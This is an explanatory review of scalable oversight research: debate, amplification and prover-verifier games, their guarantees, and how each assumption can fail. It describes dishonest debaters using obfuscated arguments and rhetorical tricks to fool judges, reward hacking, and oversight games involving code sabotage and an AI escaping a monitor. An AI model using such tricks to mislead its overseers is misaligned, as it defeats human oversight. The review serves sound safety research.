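# What debate, amplification and prover-verifier schemes are worth if their guarantees fail at scale

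## How scalable oversight protocols work and what they promise

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot judge well unaided. For example, a supervisor may have to accept or reject a long proof, a large program or an economic forecast written by a model, without the skill or time to check it. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several protocols, which are fixed rules for who says what to whom, who decides, and who earns the reward. Three families of protocol (debate, iterated amplification and prover-verifier games) each come with a guarantee, meaning a theorem or argument that the protocol rewards truth, given stated assumptions.

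### Why wrong verdicts matter

The problem starts with how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the main model learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge provides the feedback instead of people.

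Either way, the model learns whatever earns a good verdict. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. More generally, earning high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking. Flattery, bragging and misleading the user are common forms. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. They expect this to be a natural arrangement, since a developer can use last year's model to judge the training of the next.

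A small example helps in comparing the three families. Suppose a city's budget has 1,024 lines, and a model reports that they add up to $48,310,000. The finance officer can compare one line with its invoice, and can add two numbers, but has no time to add 1,024 of them. (A spreadsheet would settle this in a moment. The budget stands in for work that has no spreadsheet.)

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

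In the budget case, Alice claims the total is $48,310,000 and Bob disputes it. Alice must then give one total for lines 1 to 512 and another for lines 513 to 1,024. The officer checks that the two add up to her original claim. If the grand total is false, at least one of the halves is false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After ten splits a single line remains, and the officer looks up its invoice. In all, the officer does ten additions and one look-up. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, because Bob then has no false half to point to. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers.

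A version called cross-examination requires even less work from the judge. Alice writes out every step of the calculation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation made of *s* elementary logic operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, most of which identify the step Bob chose. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits.

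The case for debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if this is true, training will settle at a Nash equilibrium (a point where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone) in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Their formal support comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. What H can settle then depends on who is helping:

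- Alone, H settles the problems in the class P.
- If one agent supplies a solution *x* for H to check, the reachable problems have the form "there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) accepts". These make up the class NP.
- If an opponent may reply with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".
- If the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the question, debate reaches PSPACE: every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

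So the theorem reads: for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play yields the right answer. Perfect play in turn-limited Go is one such problem. Running a deterministic physical simulation for exponentially many steps is another, so long as its state stays small. A judge with modest powers could, in the ideal case, get correct answers to questions that it could never work through itself. (Mathematicians expect that each added turn really does enlarge the class, but they have not proved it. Even P versus NP was still open in December 2026, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains.)

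Irving and colleagues rightly call this an analogy, because the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that they play optimally before a judge who never errs. Later theorists have tried to weaken these assumptions. In the original scheme, an honest debater might have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can find with the effort available.

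### Iterated amplification

Amplification has no opponent. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from a person who cannot answer a hard question but can say which easier questions would help. One round goes like this:

1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. The person may then ask further subquestions, each of which goes to another copy.
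3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the result, learning to give that final answer directly.

Asked for the budget total, the officer asks for the totals of the two halves and adds them. At the beginning this is useless, because the untrained model answers at random. But the officer can handle a question about a single line by looking it up, and the model soon learns to give those answers. With a model that knows single lines, the officer can produce correct totals for pairs, and the model learns those as well. Then come groups of four, then eight. Ten doublings reach the full budget, and at no point has the officer done anything harder than one addition. To save the officer's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a separate model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. (In their own tests, one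 of which was a summing task much like this one, a hand-written algorithm played the person's part.)

If all goes well, the trained model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of that person would answer. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The gain can be small, since the model can still learn from a team that does only 10% better than a single copy. But the gain must occur at every stage, and for many real questions nobody knows whether it does.

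Irving and colleagues describe debate and amplification as approximately equivalent, because polynomially long debates and polynomially deep recursion both define PSPACE. In practice, an amplified officer must think of the right subquestions, whereas in debate Bob chooses where to look, which matters when the officer can't find the weak spot. Amplification also gives nobody an incentive to find mistakes. If a copy gets the total for lines 1 to 512 wrong and the officer does not notice, the error passes into the answer the model learns.

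### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains the checker as well as the prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a strong, untrusted prover with a weaker, trusted verifier on yes-or-no questions. The game rewards the prover when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth, and rewards the verifier for being right. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of *p*, the prover's loss is −log *p*, while the verifier's loss is −log *p* when the correct answer is "yes" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "no". The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and tries to fool it when the answer is "no".

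For the budget, a suitable question is "Does any line disagree with its invoice?" The prover sends a line number, and the verifier checks that line against its invoice and answers "yes" only if they disagree. This protocol is complete, because the prover can always reveal a mismatch if there is one, and sound, because no line number will get a "yes" from the verifier if there isn't.

The wording of the claim affects whether a prover has a short proof to send. A prover can show that a budget has an error by sending one line, but a prover rewarded for arguing "this budget is clean" would have no short proof to send, because no single line can show that the budget has no errors.

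The guarantee depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, and before seeing the case, then the game is at equilibrium exactly when the verification scheme is complete and sound. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. The theorem also assumes that training could produce a complete and sound verifier. In practice, the verifier learns from cases with known correct answers, so the city would need a stock of audited budgets before it could train a verifier for new ones.

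### During training, or every time

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused purposes of a protocol. It can be used in training, to make honesty the model's best policy, or at inference time, when the finished model is in use, to catch false answers.

During training, the protocol supplies the reward. Kenton and colleagues (2026), for example, have one AI write a solution and another criticise it, then sample the judge's verdict eight times. The solution's author receives *r*, the share of votes favouring the solution, and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25. The debate can stop after training, since, as Irving and colleagues note, the deployed model need only state its opening answer. Amplification likewise discards the tree of subquestions. The finance officer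 would see one number and no argument, and would be relying on habits the model acquired in training.

When the protocol is used at inference time, the officer runs it on every budget and reads the exchange before deciding. This takes time and computation for each question, but it can expose an individual wrong answer.

The theory of debate mostly concerns training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) stress that debate guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have been trained to convergence against the judge. Their experiments, like several others, stand in for training by prompting existing models to debate and measuring how often the judge is right. A good result is direct evidence that debate works at inference time, but only indirect evidence that it works for training.

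### What to compare a protocol with

The simplest alternative to a protocol is direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model, as when the officer skims the budget and guesses.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer to a judge, and nobody argues against it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a rater also hears from only one, possibly unreliable, expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy.

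Consultancy is a weak baseline, however. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that beating it may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore also test open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

Any such comparison needs someone who knows the right answers, but the field studies questions that people cannot check. The usual solution is sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed from an earlier proposal. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than typical people but worse than experts. The non-experts use a protocol to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. In the budget example, clerks would supervise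 the model and auditors would grade the clerks' verdicts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who cannot program but direct a model that can.

Most studies take shortcuts. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with test questions whose answers were already known. Michael and colleagues created the gap between judges and debaters artificially, by asking judges about a story that only the debaters had read. A judge who hasn't read a text may not resemble one who lacks ability. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a further gap between a supervisor reaching better verdicts and a model learning to be truthful.

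### A guarantee or an improvement

A working guarantee would be very valuable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses theory about training as its central evidence that an AI system will not do egregious harm of its own accord. But a guarantee holds either in full or not at all. If the officer misreads one invoice in a hundred, the PSPACE theorem no longer applies, and it provides no weaker guarantee for that case.

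An improvement has no such threshold. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the reward labels that a weaker judge gives after a debate with those it gives after a consultancy, or after seeing only the answer. Researchers can make that comparison today, in percentage points and at a known cost. It does not replace a guarantee, since they can test only models that already exist. But evidence can settle how much better these protocols are than the cheapest alternative, and for which uses, if the guarantees fail.

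## Working out which assumption fails and what is lost with it

Each guarantee rests on several assumptions, but few uses of a protocol need all of them. So the first step in judging a project is to list the assumptions behind its guarantee and ask, for each one, what fails if it is false and which uses still work.

The debate safety case sketch that Marie Buhl and colleagues published in 2025 is a good model. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument for its safety rests on four claims:

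1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies being mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works tolerates some errors.

Claims 3 and 4 matter almost only for a safety case. A team that uses debate to label a batch of data doesn't need them, because it can check a sample of the labels against known answers. Claims 1 and 2 contain most of the theory and break down into five assumptions: the honest side can find a winning argument, hard questions split into easy ones, the judge's errors are not systematic, training reaches the equilibrium in the theorem, and the capability gap (how much stronger the supervised model is than its judge) stays small.

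An assumption can fail gradually or silently. In a gradual failure, the protocol helps less and less, until the judge does no better than without it. This wastes money, but comparing the protocol with direct answering will reveal it. In a silent failure, the judge becomes confident of wrong verdicts, and neither the transcript nor the reward shows this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, saw a mild case in their consultancy sessions, where people grew more confident while their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Only questions with known answers can expose a silent failure. Silent failures do the most damage in training, because the model learns from the wrong verdicts.

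### The honest side can find a winning argument

In the budget example, Bob could always say which half of Alice's total was wrong because he could add up the lines himself. Debate may fail if he knows her conclusion is false but can't find the mistake.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They changed the rules several times to block other tricks, but a dishonest debater could still often build what they called an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* adds that these arguments emerged without anyone planning them, so trained debaters may well produce them too.

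Suppose that Alice's argument has 20 steps, all of which must be true, and that the judge is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge should be about 36% sure of the conclusion (0.95²⁰). This figure is the same whether all 20 steps are true or one is false, because the judge cannot tell the two arguments apart. Bob is little help, because if he points at a step at random, he has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the false one, and each miss makes Alice look honest. Whether the judge accepts or rejects arguments like this, some of those decisions will be wrong. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.5% sure of every step.

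Factoring is a case where the flaw is certain to exist. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that *x* is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. With almost no effort, she splits the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of those claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor *x* to say which, and much of modern cryptography relies on that being intractable.

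In ordinary debate, nothing alerts the judge to this failure, because the judge sees only an opponent who searched and found nothing. The failure doesn't affect uses in which a critic only has to report the errors it can find. A reviewer who catches half the bugs in a program is still useful, as long as nobody concludes that a program is correct because the reviewer reported no bugs.

### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

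In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and each combination of subclaims. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim in the same way. This repeats until a person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she did not.

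If one of the 20 steps is false and neither side can locate it, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This puts every step at 95% and the conclusion at zero, without contradiction. (The earlier 36% came from treating the doubts as independent.) If Alice picks a step at random and says that 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 nineteen times out of 20 and loses 0.95 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. If she knew where the false step was, she could avoid it and gain on average. But the proof shows that if Bob uses somewhat more computation than Alice, he can then lower that step's probability. His effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so the 20 here are only an illustration, and a practical round would have to offer a handful.

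The cost falls on honest arguments. Suppose that all 20 steps are true and Bob tells the same story. He is now completely wrong about the conclusion but only five points wrong about any single step, so Alice can only ever catch him in a small error. The protocol raises the stakes in each round to compensate, but this works only for arguments that satisfy a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means a robust argument:

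- For a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, ρ is 20. Doubts of 5% about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.
- Suppose that a claim is true if most of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. Overturning it takes 15 bad studies among the 60, or one in four, so ρ is 4. Doubts of 5% about each study put the conclusion in doubt by at most 20%.

If Alice can find no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim, even if it is true. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. When stability is missing, Alice's average payoff drops below a threshold given by the theorem, so the failure can be detected. This is a real advance on ordinary debate, where the failure would go undetected. The July 2026 revision is the version to rely on, because the first preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors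 found and fixed the error.

Two weaknesses remained. The guarantee held on average over many questions rather than for each one, and Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's in a complicated way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob, who doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

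If Alice's original answer is wrong, each run catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, the minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching her. Each run needs at most one human judgment, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgments if every claim split into 99 subclaims. Honesty is now the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, and Li and colleagues expect such an equilibrium to be easier to reach in training.

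They also proved a matching limit. No protocol that can only query human judgment, without knowing how that judgment works, can succeed with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* questions. For 20-step chains nested three deep, that is 8,000 questions, the whole tree. So a project whose questions need long, fragile arguments should not count on a cleverer protocol of this kind to need far fewer.

### Hard questions split into easy ones

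All of this assumes that a hard claim can be broken into subclaims, and those into smaller ones, until a person can judge what is left. The AI must also be able to answer every question along the way, and a person must be able to see that the subanswers support the claim above them. Amplification depends on the same kind of breakdown.

Some knowledge may not break down into small steps. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that future systems will probably surpass people more by having learned facts about the world that people have not than by raw computation. It cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If this is right, a model may often know an answer but have no such steps to support it.

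Mathematics has the opposite problem. Proofs split easily into steps, but one wrong step invalidates the whole proof, so they are extremely unstable arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a program such as Lean to check, and debate only the fuzzier subclaims.

When a question can't be split into easier ones, the failure is usually gradual. The debate ends at a question that is still too hard for the judge, who falls back on guessing. Critics who point to a specific error remain useful, as does prover-verifier training, which doesn't require splitting the question.

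### The judge's errors are not systematic

Random mistakes are easy to correct by adding judges. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 87% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single judge. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives reasons to expect people to err systematically, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

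The theorems offer no protection here, since they assume a judge who never errs. Carro and colleagues describe Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) as showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win a recursive debate, a failure known as judge hacking, and as arguing that accuracy on typical questions is the wrong thing to measure. The judge needs to be accurate on the questions an adversary can steer the debate towards. A judge who is right 99% of the time is still wrong about 80 of the 8,000 questions at the bottom of a large tree, and Alice, who decides how to split the claim, needs only one of those errors.

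Such errors are easy to produce in people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, either anchoring the reader on an early claim, padding its case, slipping in fallacies or using jargon. The trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of readers could say afterwards which side had used one. Speaking order had a larger effect. Readers were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

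The title of that paper claims more than the experiment can support. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they told the debaters to use them, so the study does not establish that training would produce such tricks. The tricks also helped both sides equally. If both debaters learn the same trick, much of the effect should cancel out, leaving noisier verdicts. An error that favours falsehood, such as a false belief the judge already holds, is more dangerous. Still, Kenton and colleagues, who have trained models by debate, expect judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

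Current AI juries are not diverse enough to be the remedy that Voudouris and colleagues suggest. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate within a jury, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Juries of Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark, and mixing model families did not make the errors independent. When Carro and colleagues gave most members of a panel of identical models the same false belief, majority voting preserved it. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after discussion in mixed panels of seven, but those judges had different personas as well as different underlying models, so the cause is unclear.

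This is the most serious of the five failures for training, because it produces no visible sign and optimisation pushes models towards it. It does less harm to labelling, where a team can measure the error rate on known cases and decide whether that rate is acceptable. For anyone testing judges, a trick that reliably fools them is a useful result.

### Training reaches the intended equilibrium

The theorems do not show that training reaches an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training has tried the better strategies. Lechner and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the choice of objective can be enough to prevent training from reaching an equilibrium.

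In the simplest example, a proposer faces the same yes-or-no question in every round and gives an answer with one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the true answer if the proposer uses the strong argument, but adopts whatever the responder says if it uses the weak one. The proposer is not told which argument is which, so it repeats one combination of answer and argument until it loses, then tries another.

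Suppose the responder minimises its worst-case loss, where a loss is any verdict for the proposer. A proposer with the right answer and the strong argument wins every round, whatever the responder does. Every strategy therefore loses every round in the worst case, so always agreeing is as good as any other strategy by this measure. If the responder always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument (one chance in four) never loses and never changes. The expected number of wrong answers over *T* rounds is therefore at least *T*/4.

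The remedy is to minimise regret, penalising the responder only for rounds it could have won. The responder then contradicts the proposer every time, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the game lasts. The proposer's expected loss is at most 1.5 under either objective, so a developer who watched only the proposer's reward would see no difference between a run that worked and one that was wrong in every round.

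Minimising regret does not fully solve the problem. In a second example, debaters who minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. Errors by the judge can also do disproportionate harm. For some problems on which cooperating learners need make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, *k* wrong labels add little more than *k* mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues constructed these examples as worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them. But they are reason enough to plant wrong answers during training and check that the opponent still attacks them.

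A project that never trains on the verdicts can ignore this assumption, since better labels are useful whether or not any equilibrium exists.

### The capability gap stays small

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability, measured by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten games in eleven. They then calculated the chance that every step succeeds in nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next.

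| Game | Overseer's task | As models get stronger | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden killer | Both roles improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | The judge improves, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | An auditor must spot sabotage in a program | Saboteurs improve faster than auditors | 10.0% |
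| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The monitor improves, the AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

Success falls further at larger gaps. Debate's far higher success rate is not directly comparable with those of the other three games, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. At this gap debate beats the coin by 1.7 points, although *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites it as the most successful of the four. The results in the third column are more encouraging, since a stronger judge did better and stronger debaters did not do more harm. All these figures are rough, because they are extrapolated from fitted lines and the models were deceptive only because they were prompted to be.

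On average, debate fails gradually as the gap grows, and verdicts get closer to chance. The judge can still end up less accurate than it would be with no protocol. Carro and colleagues asked a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, to judge claims before and after reading a debate between much stronger models, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. A team should therefore measure the benefit again whenever it changes the judge or the debaters.

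### What each failure leaves standing

| Assumption | What goes wrong | How it shows | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side can find a winning argument | False arguments win because nobody can locate the flaw. Silent in ordinary debate, visible in prover-estimator debate | On questions with known answers, the honest side loses more often as arguments get longer | Critics that report the errors they can find; debates over many separate pieces of evidence |
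| Hard questions split into easy ones | The judge ends up with a question that is still too hard. Mostly gradual | Debates end in guesses; judges cannot see how the subanswers support the claim | Critics, prover-verifier training, and the parts of the task that do split |
| The judge's errors are not systematic | Debaters win by exploiting the judge. Silent | Style or speaking order changes verdicts; extra judges do not help | Labels with a measured error rate; tests of judges. Training suffers most |
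| Training reaches the intended equilibrium | The opponent stops attacking, or the debaters settle on wrong answers. Silent | Reward stays high while accuracy stalls; planted errors go unchallenged | Labelling, grading and advice that use debate without training on it |
| The capability gap stays small | Verdicts drift towards chance. Gradual on average, but a very weak judge can do worse than alone | The advantage over direct answering shrinks with weaker judges | Uses at gaps where a team has measured a benefit, such as supervising a slightly stronger model |

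## Using debate to help people judge answers

The simplest use of debate is to help people label data. A labeller choosing between two answers reads an argument for each and then decides. Debate is worth using here if labellers make fewer mistakes with it and no cheaper method would work as well.

A team that wants to try this has four choices to make:

- what the labeller can see: only the arguments, quotations that software has matched to a source, or the source itself
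- how long the debate runs: one argument per side, or several rounds with replies and perhaps questions from the labeller
- how many people judge each question
- how to combine their verdicts: by discussion, by majority vote, or by a vote that gives confident people more weight.

What the labeller can see deserves the most attention, because it affects what a study of debate measures.

### Early studies with hidden stories

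The early human studies used hard multiple-choice questions about texts of about 5,000 words, which took about 20 minutes to read. Bowman, whose group at New York University ran the first of these studies, explained that they used reading time as a stand-in for expertise. The group wanted to know whether people could answer reliably without spending those 20 minutes.

The first experiments found that debate did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct option and one for a wrong option. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy was again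 about the same with or without the debate.

Michael and colleagues got a positive result in 2023 with the same kind of question. They used skilled human debaters, ran longer debates and let judges ask questions. Judges could see only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Because several features of the design changed at once, we can't tell from the two sets of studies which one made the difference.

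In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. People who read a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges answer correctly. In consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant and were less accurate as a result. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later found a similar contrast with AI judges, who became more accurate when models were trained to win debates but not when consultants were trained to persuade.

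### Why a hidden text may measure retrieval

The gain of 28 percentage points may not reflect better judgement. Suppose a question asks why a character left home, and one line of the story gives the reason. The honest debater quotes that line, and the judge, who had been guessing, learns the answer without having to weigh a difficult argument. In the budget example, this is like keeping the invoices from the finance officer and letting Bob produce the one that matters.

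A better test of judgement would give some judges either the same quotations without the arguments or a search box. If they did as well as judges who read a debate, the benefit of debate would have come from finding the evidence.

Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that hiding a text from the judge imitates only a gap in access to facts. They expect very capable AI to differ from people in reasoning and creativity too. When they tested AI judges on tasks with nothing hidden, debate had no consistent advantage over direct answering.

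Retrieval is still useful to many labelling teams. Someone checking an answer about a 300-page contract or a week of server logs has much the same problem as a judge who hasn't read the story. The hidden-text studies are therefore relevant to such work, although a good search tool may achieve the same gain at lower cost.

### People judging without a hidden text

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported a test with no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, one statement says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other says that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up. No domain expert checked the statements.

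Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They wrote simultaneously, and the order of their arguments was swapped between versions to cancel any advantage of position. Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after the session. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The five experiments produced 507 usable human judgements.

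| What happened between the two answers | Correct before | Correct after | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Read a debate, then majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, then vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 → 68 |
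| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56 → 71 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AIs | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63 → 76 |

Only the plain debate and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains in accuracy.

The main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 people. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depends heavily on who took part.

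Before each session, participants answered a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly, randomly dropping some of the larger group where needed. They had also written each false statement to fit the wrong answer. Of the 92 people, 45 gave the wrong answer, and only 20% of them initially chose the right statement, compared with 62% of the rest. This pulled overall initial accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

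So part of the 16-point gain is recovery from a low start that the study design created. Final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing, with 53 of 92 people correct and a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. The people who began with the wrong general belief were still below chance after the debate, at 44%.

A team with better-informed labellers should expect a smaller gain. If only one labeller in five held the wrong belief, the same group results would imply a rise from about 53% to 65%, or 12 points instead of 16. This estimate is rough because the change within each group was not statistically significant.

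Consultancy did not help, but the comparison with debate is less clear than it looks in the table. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points lower than the debate group's, but with groups of 80 and 92 people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

A team that only wanted correct labels for these questions would have got far better ones by asking a model. Without any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. *Confirmation bias* recommends checking whether a protocol beats simply deferring to the AI that people are supposed to supervise, and debate would probably have failed that check here. The human result is relevant when deference is too risky, for example because the team is trying to find out whether the model is honest.

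The same experiments gave mixed results when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models already knew most of the facts.

### Several judges, and how to combine them

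Weighted voting produced the best human result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Each person's vote counts in proportion to their confidence after the debate. If two people choose statement A with a confidence of 40 each and one chooses statement B with a confidence of 90, B wins by 90 to 80.

Carro and colleagues formed these juries after the fact, by sorting people who had separately read the same debate in different experiments into 72 groups of three. This is a reasonable way to study voting, since the voters would not have talked to each other anyway. Weighted voting got 47 of the groups right and a plain majority vote got 45. With so few groups, a difference of two is too small to favor weighting, so a team should choose whichever method is easier to run.

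As with the AI juries, voting did not correct shared errors. In groups where most members started with the wrong general belief, weighted voting ended at 44% accuracy, compared with 86% in the other groups.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. In the human groups, a coordinator ran a three-to-ten-minute conversation after everyone had read the debate. Accuracy went from 63.0% before the conversation to 62.2% after it, while mean confidence rose from 66 to 71. Having three people vote separately is therefore preferable to having them discuss the debate in a chat room.

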